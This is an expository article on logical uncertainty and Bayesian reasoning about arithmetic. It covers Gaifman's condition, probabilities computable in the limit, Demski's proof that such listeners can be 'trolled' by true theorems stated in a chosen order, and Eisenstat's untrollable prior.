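It follows that the probability of "A holds for every x" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that A holds for all numbers up to n. This condition seems reasonable. If all swans are on a numbered list, "all swans are white" means only that swan 0 is white, swan 1 is white, and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition must hold if only the standard numbers are allowed. Dropping it therefore requires allowing non-standard structures, which satisfy PA's axioms but contain additional "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

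They also prove that adding Gaifman's condition to full coherence leaves no room for uncertainty about arithmetic. Consider Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, PA can verify it for each even number separately, so "it holds up to n" is a theorem for every n, and a coherent listener gives it probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, the listener must then already give the whole conjecture probability 1. If the conjecture is false, PA can prove that some number is a counterexample, so the listener must already give the conjecture probability 0.

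The same reasoning extends to more complicated sentences. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number x, there is a pair of primes above x that differ by 2. If it is true, PA can prove each case by exhibiting a pair, so the conjecture has probability 1. If it is false, there is some k above which no such pairs exist. "There are no such pairs above k" is then a true claim about all numbers, so it has probability 1 for the same reason Goldbach's conjecture does if true. The twin prime conjecture contradicts this claim, so it must have probability 0. Repeating the argument for longer chains of "for every" and "there is" covers all of arithmetic, so the probabilities match the truth exactly and are again undefinable.

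### Computable in the limit

If the probabilities need only respect what PA proves, the listener can be uncertain about undecidable sentences. Some fully coherent probabilities are then computable in the limit, meaning a program can print an endless series of guesses for each sentence that eventually get and stay as close as one likes to its probability. The program need not indicate when the guesses have become that close.

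In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a simple program that starts every sentence at 0, searches through all proofs, and changes a sentence's value to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, exactly the theorems have the value 1. But these values are not coherent, because an undecidable sentence and its negation both stay at 0, although their probabilities should add up to 1.

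Mercier and colleagues fix this with a standard construction in logic. It goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one, unless the sentence contradicts PA together with those already accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. A program can't always tell whether there is a contradiction, but it can accept a sentence provisionally and keep looking for one. If it finds one, it reverses the decision and reconsiders every later sentence. The decision about the first sentence changes at most once. After it has settled, the decision about the second can change at most once more, and so on, so every decision eventually settles. Giving probability 1 to the sentences that are accepted in the end and 0 to those that are rejected is fully coherent.

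A listener with only these extreme probabilities could never learn by conditioning, but it can average several such assignments. For example, one run of the construction could begin by accepting "PA is consistent" and another by accepting its negation. Both runs can proceed because PA proves neither statement, assuming it proves nothing false. If each run has weight 1/2, "PA is consistent" has probability 1/2 and every theorem still has probability 1. Mercier and colleagues use the same method with different empirical observations as starting points. The conditional probabilities are also computable in the limit, since each is a ratio of two values that are computable in the limit.

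The guesses at any finite time put no bounds on the final value. Even after a sentence's value has stayed at 1 for a billion steps, the program may find a contradiction on the next step and change the value to 0. It may later change it back to 1 because it has reversed a decision about an earlier sentence. By contrast, if guesses can only rise, each guess is a lower bound on the final value.

No program can always calculate how long to wait for a guess that is accurate to within a given margin, such as 1%. If one could, it could wait that long and report the guess, so the probabilities would be computable. Nor can a program produce reliable lower bounds that approach the true probability of every sentence. A lower bound of 0.3 on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound of 0.7 on the probability of A, and with bounds on both sides a program could compute A's probability to any accuracy.

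Mercier and colleagues prove the impossibility in another way. They start with any fully coherent probabilities and go through all sentences, choosing each sentence or its negation so that the choices so far have a positive probability of all being true together. The chosen sentences form a consistent theory that extends PA and settles every question. If the probabilities were computable, a program could make all these choices, because it can confirm that a probability is positive by approximating it closely enough. But J. Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a theory.

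They conclude that, for finite beings, probabilities computable only in the limit are as useless as undefinable ones. They contrast such probabilities with statistical methods that are exact only for infinitely large samples, but whose error often shrinks at a known rate. This seems right for the construction they describe, but a sequence of guesses could still be useful if it was good before it settled. Abram Demski's 2012 prior, which builds a theory by sampling sentences at random, is also coherent and computable in the limit. Logical inductors, too, become coherent only in the limit, but their guesses along the way must also satisfy a condition.

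### Learning universal claims from examples

A limited version of Gaifman's condition would require a listener to become certain of every true universal claim whose instances a program can check, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, but not to be right about more complicated sentences. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved, in a report from a July 2013 workshop that MIRI released in 2014, that a listener who meets this condition and some plausible coherence conditions must end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y".

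A self-referring sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose the listener produces a computable sequence of estimates for every sentence. The estimates settle on fully coherent probabilities and give probability 1 to every true universal claim of the checkable kind. Just as D can refer to its own text, we can construct a sentence G that PA proves to be equivalent to the following claim:

*The listener's estimates of the probability of G fall below 1% again and again, without end.*

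Suppose G is false. Then, after some step, the listener's estimates for G never fall below 1%. This is a true universal claim that a program can check for each later step, so the listener's probability for it approaches 1. But the claim implies that G is false, so the listener's probability for G must approach 0. Its estimates for G would then fall below 1%, which is a contradiction.

So G is true, and the estimates fall below 1% infinitely often. Since they settle on a single value, that value is at most 1%. The listener ends up almost certain that G is false, even though it is true. The same argument works with any positive percentage in place of 1%.

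*Logical Induction* describes a related result by Sawin and Demski. Suppose the listener becomes certain of true universal claims as it sees more of their instances, but is never completely certain of anything without a proof or disproof. If its probabilities are also even weakly coherent in the limit, no program can approximate them. This excludes a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues. Logical inductors avoid the problem by giving up certainty about some true universal claims.

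The theorem can also reveal problems in new proposals. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposed a condition called uniform coherence, and a commenter pointed out that it would make a listener certain of every true sentence of one kind. The listener would therefore have to disbelieve other true sentences, so the commenter thought the condition was probably not quite what was wanted.

### Weaker standards

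Philosophers have long looked for standards that a limited reasoner could meet. Any computable standard must allow some theorems probabilities that are no higher, or only negligibly higher, than those of some refutable sentences. Their proposals differ in which logical relations the listener must still respect.

One traditional defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together are certain to lose them money. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can make one by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. For example, a bookmaker who has factored N can profit from a listener who gives "N has an even number of prime factors" a probability of 50%. Hacking's milder rule from 1967 covers only the implications that the listener has already proved.

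Daniel Garber (1983) added statements such as "A implies B" to the language as basic sentences that the listener can be uncertain about. The listener must still follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and must accept B if it accepts A and "A implies B". Learning a proof then becomes an ordinary update on new information. But the listener's initial opinions about what implies what can be almost anything. According to *Logical Induction*, Eells found flaws in Garber's arguments and in Hacking's solution.

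In 2004, Gaifman proposed probabilities over limited collections of sentences, which have to be coherent only relative to limited deductive resources. This keeps the usual rules within each collection but gives up on a single set of probabilities for all of arithmetic. Richard Pettigrew (2021) developed Hacking's idea by letting the listener spread its probabilities over every possibility it has not yet ruled out, including some that are logically impossible. He also described how the listener should update when it learns a logical fact. He required logical omniscience only of ideal reasoners with no limits on computing or memory.

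Mercier and colleagues suggest exploring "impossible worlds", which need not be consistent. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) describes another compromise, in which logically equivalent sentences can have different probabilities, but the probabilities of related sentences still constrain each other.

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Josiah Lopez-Wild argues that a limited agent's probabilities should obey the addition rule for infinitely many alternatives, not just for finitely many. His reason is that no program can compute probabilities that obey the rule only for finitely many alternatives, so limited agents cannot have them. By the same reasoning, full coherence over arithmetic would be the wrong standard for a limited agent.

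A simple standard requires only that the listener obey the probability rules for "and", "or" and "not". Such a listener is propositionally coherent. It gives "A or not A" a probability of 1, but it doesn't have to recognise that PA's axioms imply that there is no largest prime.

A program can easily meet this standard. Suppose the listener treats each basic sentence, meaning one not built from others with "and", "or" or "not", as an independent fair coin flip. To find the probability of a compound sentence with n different basic parts, it lists all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false and calculates the fraction that make the sentence true. If A and B are different basic sentences, "A and B" has probability 1/4 and "A or B" has probability 3/4. The calculation becomes slow as n grows, but it always ends. The listener can then learn mathematics by updating on theorems as it hears them.

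### Does updating create a new obstacle?

Even if the starting probabilities are computable, the updated ones might not be. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) show in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that this depends on the kind of information the listener receives.

A listener can compute the probability of A given B when B has a positive, computable probability. It approximates P(A and B) and P(B) closely enough and divides. It can also simulate the situation many times, discard the runs in which B does not happen, and count how often A happens in the rest. If B has a probability of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 1,000 simulations for each one kept. Statements are finite strings of symbols, so the listener can update on "the speaker said X" in this way if it has a computable model of the speaker that gives X a positive probability.

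The calculation may still take far too long. Ackerman and colleagues mention random strings scrambled with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, if a listener knows that N is the product of two randomly chosen primes, finding the probabilities of those primes given N amounts to factoring N.

Updating on a continuous quantity, such as an exact length, is more difficult. Any particular exact value usually has probability 0, so the listener can't just divide. Ackerman and colleagues construct a case in which a program can generate the data but no program can compute the update:

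1. Number all computer programs and pick one at random, making each program one fifth as likely as the one before it.
2. Run the chosen program while producing the binary digits of a number x between 0 and 1, one digit for each step.
3. Make each digit a fair coin flip, except for the digit at the step when the program halts. That digit is 0 with probability 2/3.

To compute the probability that the chosen program was, say, number 7 given the whole of x, the listener has to add up a factor for every program, weighted by that program's starting probability. The factor is 1 if the program never halts, because it then makes every x equally likely. If the program halts, the factor is either 4/3 or 2/3, depending on the digit of x at that step.

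Apart from a constant multiplier, this total is a number written in base 5. Each program that never halts contributes the digit 3, and each program that halts contributes a 2 or a 4. Anyone who could compute the updated probabilities could therefore work out which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

The problem disappears if the measurement has random error that is independent of everything else and has a suitably smooth, computable distribution. Many ordinary scientific measurements meet these conditions. The problem does not arise for a listener that hears finite statements.

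If a listener's starting probabilities are computable and propositionally coherent, then however many theorems it updates on, it will still give probability 0 to all of PA's theorems being true together. Let c be the starting probability that they are all true. As the listener hears more theorems, the starting probability that all those it has heard are true falls towards c. If c were positive, this probability would eventually be less than 4/3 of c, and the listener would then be more than 75% sure that all the theorems were true. Each theorem would have a probability above 3/4, and each refutable sentence a probability below 1/4. These probabilities would still be computable, because the listener had conditioned on only finitely many statements. Cutting them at 1/2 would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do this, so c must be 0.

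So c must be 0. Whatever computable probabilities the listener starts with, and however many theorems it has heard, the remaining theorems include some that it considers unlikely to all be true. A speaker can choose which of them to state next.

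## How can true theorems, told in a chosen order, move a belief anywhere?

A listener with computable probabilities always doubts some of the theorems it has not yet heard. A speaker who wants to lower the listener's belief in a sentence x can pick one of these theorems and truthfully say that x implies it.

Demski proved several versions of this result in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. The simplest, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns a listener whose probabilities are computable and propositionally coherent. The listener must give every theorem a positive probability, because it could not condition on a theorem with probability 0. When it hears a theorem, it conditions on it without considering why the speaker chose it. By stating only theorems, the speaker can take any sentence to which the listener gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 and push that probability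 as close to 0 or 1 as it likes.

### Implying something doubtful

The easiest listener to manipulate is one that treats every basic sentence as a fair coin flip. Let x be "N has an even number of prime factors", where N is the thousand-digit number that the listener can't factor, and let y be "2 + 3 = 5". Peano arithmetic (PA) proves y, but nobody has told the listener this, so it gives y a probability of 1/2. The speaker says, "If N has an even number of prime factors, then 2 + 3 = 5."

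In logic, "x implies y" rules out only the case in which x is true and y is false. Since y is a theorem, "x implies y" is a theorem too, whatever x is.

| x | y | Probability before | Probability after hearing "x implies y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| True | False | 1/4 | 0 |
| False | True | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| False | False | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The probability of x falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, although the speaker has revealed nothing about the factors of N.

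The calculation is much the same for other listeners. The statement removes the part of x's probability in which y is false and removes nothing from the probability of not-x. Therefore:

odds of x afterwards = P(x and y) ÷ P(not-x) = odds of x before × P(y, given x)

The speaker only needs some theorem that the listener doubts, given x, and every listener of this kind has one, though most would not doubt that 2 + 3 = 5. If the listener gave every theorem a probability above 51%, given x, it would give every refutable sentence less than 49%, and no computable probabilities can separate theorems from refutable sentences in this way. So at least one theorem must have a probability of 51% or less, given x.

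The same argument works for any figure above 50%. It also works for 50% itself if a program can compare the listener's probabilities with 1/2 exactly, and Demski states the theorem in this form.

A speaker who knows the listener's program can find a suitable theorem mechanically. It lists the theorems of PA, estimates the listener's probability for each one given x, and stops once it confirms that one of these probabilities is below, say, 52%. The search always ends because at least one theorem has a probability of 51% or less.

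To raise the probability of x, the speaker says "not-x implies y", using a theorem y that the listener doubts given not-x. This lowers the odds of not-x and so raises the odds of x. If every statement changes the odds by a factor of exactly 2, a listener that starts at even odds moves as follows:

| What the speaker has said so far | Odds of x | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
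| One statement of the form "x implies y" | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Three such statements | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Ten such statements | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Those ten, then ten of the form "not-x implies y" | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Those ten, then twenty of the form "not-x implies y" | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

If each statement multiplied the odds by 0.52 instead of 0.5, the speaker would need eleven statements rather than ten to bring the odds below 1 to 1,000.

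Limiting the number of statements would not protect the listener. The speaker could combine the first ten into one, "x implies that y₁, y₂, … and y₁₀ are all true", with the same effect.

### Half a theorem

A theorem y is equivalent to two statements taken together, "x implies y" and "not-x implies y". The first can only lower the odds of x, and the second can only raise them. A speaker who states y itself gives the listener both halves and multiplies the odds of x by

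P(y, given x) ÷ P(y, given not-x)

The coin-flip listener sees no connection between "2 + 3 = 5" and the factors of N, so for that listener this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The speaker in the example changed the listener's belief by stating one half of a theorem and withholding the other.

Mathematicians sometimes learn that one statement implies another before they know whether either is true, even when no one is trying to mislead them. In 1923, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The hypothesis is an unproved conjecture that would give precise information about how the primes are distributed. In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved the same result without assuming the hypothesis.

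Suppose someone gave the hypothesis a probability of 50% in 1922, and thought the claim was 80% likely if the hypothesis was true and 70% likely if it was false. They should have lowered the probability of the hypothesis to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%, in 1923, and raised it to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, in 1937. Between those dates they knew that the hypothesis implied the claim, but didn't yet know whether the claim was true.

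A listener who conditions on a finite set of statements ends up with the same beliefs whatever order it heard them in. If the speaker in the example went on to state y₁ to y₁₀ outright, the coin-flip listener would return to even odds. The order matters because it determines which statements the listener has heard so far. The speaker can eventually reveal old theorems in full, as long as it keeps finding new ones to reveal only in part.

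A commenter on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggested that the belief might stay within a reasonable range if the theorem prover always followed "x implies y" with "not-x implies y". Together the two statements are equivalent to y, so hearing both would leave the coin-flip listener's belief in x unchanged whenever y was a basic sentence unrelated to x. But other listeners may see connections between x and many theorems. For them, each pair could multiply the odds of x by a ratio below 1, and the suggestion doesn't rule out a long run of such pairs pushing the odds towards 0.

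Asking for proofs might also help a little. If the speaker proves "x implies y" by first proving y, a listener that updates on every line of the proof also learns y. The theorem is about a listener that updates only on the conclusion. A busy listener might plausibly do this, but it would be discarding information it already has.

In Demski's example, the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, but the other standard axioms of set theory do not prove the paradox by themselves, so nobody is withholding a proof that it holds regardless. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the axiom and thinks the paradox only 10% likely if the axiom is true. On learning of the implication, they should multiply their odds of 9 to 1 by 0.1, which lowers the axiom's probability to 47%. The troll relies on the same update, but uses consequences that are true whether or not x is.

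Under this rule, learning "x implies y" never raises the probability of x, however welcome y is. If y already seemed nearly certain given x, the implication makes almost no difference. But the axiom of choice gains support when a mathematician learns that it follows from something plausible, such as the principle that every vector space has a basis.

### Back and forth without end

After updating on a theorem, the listener still meets all the assumptions. Its new probabilities are still propositionally coherent, and it can compute each one by dividing one old probability by another. Every theorem still has a positive probability, because the old probability that any two theorems are both true was positive. The speaker can therefore repeat the trick as often as it likes, as long as x remains unsettled.

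If x is a theorem, the speaker can push its probability towards 0 but never to 0, since "x and y" is also a theorem and has a positive probability. The listener grows more confident, wrongly, that x is false until it sees a proof of x. At odds of 1 to 1,024 on x, it would accept a bet that loses it $1,000 if x is true and wins it $1 if x is false. If x is refutable, the speaker can push its probability towards 1 in the same way.

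If x is undecidable, no proof in PA will ever end the manipulation. Some listeners, including the coin-flip listener, give a probability of 0 only to sentences that contradict what they have heard by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Such a listener's probability for x never reaches exactly 0 or 1, where it would get stuck, so the speaker can swing it between 0.1% and 99.9% for ever.

Demski also showed that a speaker can cause such swings while the listener receives theorems from another source. Suppose the listener's own prover supplies one theorem a day. On day n, the speaker can take the first n sentences that are still unsettled and push the odds of each below 1 to 2ⁿ and then above 2ⁿ to 1. The speaker doesn't suppress or delay any of the prover's theorems, but the listener's beliefs about some sentences never converge.

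### Updating on "PA proves it"

So far the listener has updated on y, but it actually learned that someone had proved y. The usual advice about filtered evidence is to update on the fact that the speaker said something, so it seems natural to try updating on "PA proves y" instead. Demski was already working on such a listener, for reasons unrelated to trolls, when he found the manipulation result.

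Demski wanted a reasoner whose earlier self would approve of how it later changed its mind, a property called reflective consistency. A reasoner can lose this property when it learns mathematics. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, he describes a bet with a nearly all-knowing being that has computed the millionth binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, the being asks the reasoner for $100. If it is 1, the being gives the reasoner $10,000, but only if the reasoner would have paid the $100 had the digit been 0.

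Before computing the digit, the reasoner should want to be someone who pays, since that is worth $4,950 on average. But if it proves that the digit is 0 and discards the other possibility, it sees only a loss of $100 and refuses to pay. Its earlier self would have preferred it not to use the proof in this way.

Demski responded by judging plans with a fixed set of starting probabilities that reflect little mathematical knowledge. When the possibilities don't affect one another, unlike in the bet, the later beliefs should be the conditional probabilities that the earlier self would have used. He argued that the earlier self would approve of an update on "PA proves y" but not on y itself, because it doesn't simply trust whatever its later self will prove.

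This also lets the listener treat outside sources like its own prover. If it knows another computer is running the same proof search, it should learn as much from that computer's output as from its own prover's. Demski calls such updates naturalistic.

He had reached a similar conclusion with a betting argument in *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*. Suppose the listener gives x a 60% probability conditional on its prover finding a certain proof by tomorrow, but would actually move to 40% if the prover found it. Today a bookmaker sells the listener a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if x is true, with a full refund if the prover doesn't find the proof by tomorrow. If the prover does find it, the bookmaker buys the bet back for 40 cents. The listener either loses 20 cents or breaks even.

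To avoid such losses, the listener must set its new probability equal to its old conditional probability given a statement about the prover. Demski acknowledged a weakness in this argument. Elsewhere he assumed the bookmaker knew no more mathematics than the listener, but here the bookmaker also had to be able to settle bets on what the prover would find. His only justification for this was that the argument needed it.

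Demski's listener believes that anything PA proves is true. It also accepts the other principles about provability in a system called GLS, for example that if PA proves "x implies y" and x, then it proves y. A program can work out what follows from these principles, so they don't make the listener's probabilities uncomputable. To assign the probabilities, Demski imagined drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that, according to GLS, does not contradict those already kept. The probability of x is the chance that this process eventually keeps x.

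A troll can manipulate this listener too, but less directly. Call x irrefutable if PA does not prove its negation. The speaker works on the listener's belief that x is irrefutable:

1. If x is irrefutable, PA cannot prove both "x implies y" and "x implies not-y", because together they would refute x. Given that x is irrefutable, the listener's probabilities for these two proofs therefore add up to at most 1.
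2. Suppose that, given that x is irrefutable, the listener were more than 51% sure for every theorem y that PA proves "x implies y". By step 1, it would be less than 49% sure of this for every refutable y. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. So there must be some theorem y for which the listener's probability is at most 51%.
3. The speaker proves "x implies y" for this y. If x is refutable, PA proves that x implies everything, so the listener would have been certain to see such a proof exist. The update therefore multiplies the odds that x is irrefutable by at most 0.51.
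4. The listener believes that PA proves only truths, so it considers x irrefutable if x is true. The probability of x can't exceed the probability that x is irrefutable, and repeating the trick pushes both towards 0.

Demski's proof of the same theorem uses a lemma that takes one inequality in the wrong direction. Step 2 avoids this mistake by working directly with the probability that PA proves "x implies y".

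To push x up, the speaker pushes not-x down in the same way. The speaker can push x down only if the listener starts out unsure whether PA refutes x, and can push it up only if the listener starts out unsure whether PA proves x. This requirement protects the listener in some cases. For example, "PA is consistent" is undecidable, and the speaker can talk the coin-flip listener into or out of it. Demski's listener is certain of it from the start, because it believes that PA proves only truths. For this reason Demski calls updating on y itself "a little worse".

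The listener cannot escape manipulation by gradually becoming sure which sentences are undecidable. Suppose that, for every sentence, it eventually ruled out either a proof or a refutation. It never rules out a proof of a theorem, or a refutation of a refutable sentence. A program can detect when Demski's listener rules one out, so by waiting it could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. Some sentences must therefore remain open to manipulation for ever.

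At first Demski found the result "concerning but not yet totally damning". He thought a listener that updated in this way would be easier to troll, but one that did not would have reason to change its own program. Being trollable might be acceptable, in his view, if it came with better decisions overall.

He soon became less convinced that there was any benefit to be had. In June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he pointed out two gaps in his case for updating on provability. The first was that "PA proves y" differs from "my later self will have a proof of y". His listener could imagine a later self holding an apparent proof of y when PA did not prove y. To use a proof, the listener would need some special connection to its own prover, and so would be treating that prover differently from others after all.

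The second gap was more important. An earlier self can approve of its later self's plans without predicting its later beliefs, as long as it defers to them. This means that if it learned its later self would give x a probability of 70%, it would give x 70% too. For example, a listener could plan to run a long calculation and accept the answer without knowing how each new proof will affect it.

If a listener's earlier self knew exactly how its later self would respond to each proof, and trusted that response, deferring to the later self would amount to updating by conditional probability. But a listener with limited computing power often can't know this, so it may respond to proofs in some other way without its earlier self having any reason to object. In *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2018), Demski called the wish for such a response the "two-update problem",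 because a reasoner that keeps checking its beliefs for consistency seems to need a second, non-Bayesian kind of update for mathematics.

### Can the listener predict the speaker?

If the suggestion Demski heard at MIRI is right, a listener that expects a run of theorems against x should barely change its belief in x when it hears them.

The statement "x implies y" is automatically true if x is false, and if x is true, it is true exactly when y is. Learning that it is true therefore multiplies the odds of x by P(y, given x). If the listener is already 99% sure of y given x, the odds of x fall by only 1%.

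The speaker does not need large steps. A reader of Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), a hand-drawn account of these results, noticed that the factor of 1/2 in the original proof affects only the speaker's speed. The speaker's success depends on whether the product of all the factors eventually reaches 0.

| Listener's probability for each new y, given x and what it has heard | Effect on the odds of x |
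|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, … | Halved each time, so 1 to 1,024 after 10 statements |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, … | Divided by n + 1 after n statements, so 1 to 1,024 after 1,023 statements |
| 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, 24/25, … | Never below half the starting odds |

In the middle row, the listener is more than 99.9% sure of the last of the 1,023 statements before hearing it. It has learned to predict the speaker very well but still ends up almost certain that x is false. In the bottom row, it learns fast enough to avoid this. The question is whether a listener with computable, propositionally coherent probabilities can always learn that fast.

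True theorems told in a chosen order can't move a belief anywhere, even if the speaker follows a simple and completely predictable plan. Suppose the speaker goes through the theorems of PA in a fixed order, y₁, y₂, y₃, ..., and says "x implies y₁", then "x implies y₂", and so on. After n statements, the listener's odds of x equal the original odds times the listener's original probability, given x, that the first n theorems are all true. That probability never rises as n grows, so it approaches a limit.

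That limit must be 0, because the listener's probabilities given x are computable and propositionally coherent, and any such probabilities assign probability 0 to all of PA's theorems being true together. The speaker can therefore make the odds of x as low as it likes.

The same list works against every listener of this kind, so this speaker does not need to know anything about the listener or search for theorems the listener doubts. If the speaker can also see the listener's current odds on x, it can run through the list with "x implies …" until the odds fall below 1 to 1,000, then start the list again with "not-x implies …" until they rise above 1,000 to 1.

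How long it takes to move a belief depends on the listener. A listener that already knew the first billion theorems on the list would not change its beliefs during the first billion statements. But no listener of this kind is permanently immune, and in a sense such a listener never stops being surprised. Statisticians often measure a forecaster's loss by adding up the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each event that happened. Demski notes in *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* that any computable probability distribution has an infinite total loss on the question of what follows logically from what. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he recalls hearing this described as a theorem that all mathematicians go to "Bayesian hell".

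The result also ruled out something he had hoped for when he first published the manipulation theorem: that a listener could be safe against any speaker with less computing power than itself, so that "successful trolls need more processing power than their targets". He had thought this unlikely even then. A program that lists theorems by checking one possible proof after another is very simple, yet a far more powerful listener may still fail to predict its output well enough to be safe.

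Demski draws the conclusion that at least one of three things has to give:

- The listener's probabilities can be uncomputable. This removes the obstacle, but no program can then have them.
- They can be incoherent, so that they do not always obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The proof needs these rules both to calculate the effect of each statement and to show that refutable sentences have low probabilities.
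- The listener can be a weaker learner, one that doesn't become practically certain of a pattern however long the pattern continues.

The third option does not protect a listener that still updates only on what is true or provable, because that is the kind of listener the troll defeats. A listener that updates on what the speaker said and when has more flexibility. If x is false, "x implies y" must be true, but the speaker need not have said it. The statement can therefore surprise the listener whether or not x is true, and the two surprises may partly cancel. Eisenstat's prior in *An Untrollable Mathematician* uses this by modelling the order of the statements.

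### Knowing the theorems first

A listener that updates in the ordinary way cannot be trolled from outside if it always proves the theorems before the speaker states them. Once it has proved y, it gives y a probability of 1, so hearing "x implies y" does not change its beliefs.

To be safe, the listener must be fast enough to prove theorems before the speaker announces them, while following its own search order. Suppose instead that it notices the speaker is working through consequences of x and hurries to prove the next few first. If these include "x implies y" but not y, the listener will update on exactly the statements the speaker would have chosen, with the same effect as if the speaker had announced them.

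Even then, the listener's own prover might find theorems in a misleading order. In 2016, Demski did not know whether any order would make his provability listener's beliefs converge.

An ordinary prover probably wouldn't behave like the troll in the examples. If "x implies y" is a theorem only because y is, the easiest way to prove it is usually to prove y and add a step or two. A prover that tries short proofs first would find y before the implication, and the implication would have no effect. The exceptions are theorems that are much easier to prove if x is assumed. For example, mathematicians proved the claim about sums of three primes with such an assumption fourteen years before they proved it without one.

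## Can a prior be built that no order of true statements can push to an extreme?

A prior that no order of true statements can push to an extreme can be built if the listener updates on which statement it heard at each point, as well as on that statement being true. Sam Eisenstat devised one, and Demski described it in January 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It slightly modifies a prior that Demski had proposed six years earlier.

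### Drawing sentences at random

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), imagined a process that builds a theory at random, one sentence at a time. Every sentence has a fixed, positive chance of coming up on any single draw, which we will call its weight. The weights add up to 1, and longer sentences generally have less. If we start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the process works as follows:

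1. Draw a sentence.
2. Keep it, unless it contradicts the axioms together with the sentences kept so far.
3. Go back to step 1, and continue for ever.

The probability of x is the chance that the process ever keeps x. A theorem can't contradict a consistent collection that includes the axioms, so the process keeps it the first time it comes up, and its probability is 1. For every sentence x, the process eventually keeps either x or not-x. Demski proved that the resulting probabilities are fully coherent.

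No program can carry out step 2 reliably, because the shortest proof of a contradiction may be longer than any proof the program has checked. Demski's approximation repeats the process many times, searches longer for contradictions in each run, and records how often x comes up before not-x. That frequency reaches the right probability only in the limit.

Eisenstat made two changes. First, the process discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can always check by going through the combinations of true and false. Second, the nth sentence kept stands for the nth statement the listener will hear, so when the listener hears s as its nth statement, it updates on "the nth statement was s".

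To update, the listener puts the statements it has heard at the start of the sequence and lets the process continue from there. Its new probability for x is the chance that the process then keeps x.

### Why the speaker cannot reach 0 or 1

Suppose x is unsettled, meaning that both x and not-x are still consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with everything the listener has heard. The next sentence the process keeps could be x. The chance of this is at least the weight of x, since discarding the inconsistent sentences only raises the chances of the others. The same goes for not-x. Therefore:

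weight of x ≤ probability of x ≤ 1 − weight of not-x

The argument makes no assumption about how the speaker chose the earlier statements, how many there were, or in what order they came.

Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (2013), a note from a MIRI workshop, had already listed a floor like this among the properties of a good prior, so that a listener doesn't treat something that may turn out to be true as negligible. Demski's 2012 prior starts with such a floor, but conditioning on well-chosen statements can push the listener's probability below it. In Eisenstat's version, the floor holds after every update.

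### A case with six sentences

Suppose there are only six sentences. A, not-A, B and not-B each have a weight of 0.2, and "A implies B" and its negation each have a weight of 0.1. The negation means that A is true and B is false.

| First statement | Chance | Probability of A afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| not-A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| not-B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
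| "A implies B" | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.0375 |
| Negation of "A implies B" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The products add up to 0.5375, the listener's starting probability for A. It is above one half because the negation of "A implies B" entails A, while "A implies B" on its own does not settle whether A is true.

The figure of 0.375 is the listener's probability for A just after hearing "A implies B". The next new sentence is equally likely to be A, not-A, B or not-B. A is true if that sentence is A, and false if it is not-A or not-B. If it is B, the implication no longer matters and A has probability 0.5. The average is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375.

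A listener with the same starting probabilities who conditioned only on "A implies B" being true would move to 0.339. That listener also counts the sequences in which the implication appears later or follows from something else. The two answers are close after one statement, but the difference grows as the speaker continues.

To see this, we can replace B with many unrelated sentences B₁, B₂, and so on. A and not-A keep their weights of 0.2 each, and we divide the 0.4 that belonged to B and not-B equally among the new sentences and their negations. The implications "A implies B₁", "A implies B₂" and so on share the remaining 0.2 with their negations. The speaker now states all the implications. The last column shows the listener from the manipulation theorem, who treats each basic sentence as a fair coin flip and conditions on each implication being true.

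| Implications heard | Probability of A, Eisenstat's prior | Probability of A, coin-flip listener |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 33.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 33.4% | Less than 1 in 10³⁰ |

The speaker can invent any number of consequences of A, but they share a fixed amount of weight. When there are very many, the probability of A depends on whether the process reaches A, with weight 0.2, before it reaches not-A or the negation of some consequence, with a combined weight of 0.4. The probability therefore settles near one third. It could approach the floor of 0.2 only if nearly everything else the listener might hear next would refute A.

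The protection in Eisenstat's approach comes from updating on each statement's place in the sequence, not from the starting probabilities. Those probabilities are computable and propositionally coherent, so the manipulation theorem applies to anyone who uses them and conditions only on the truth of each statement.

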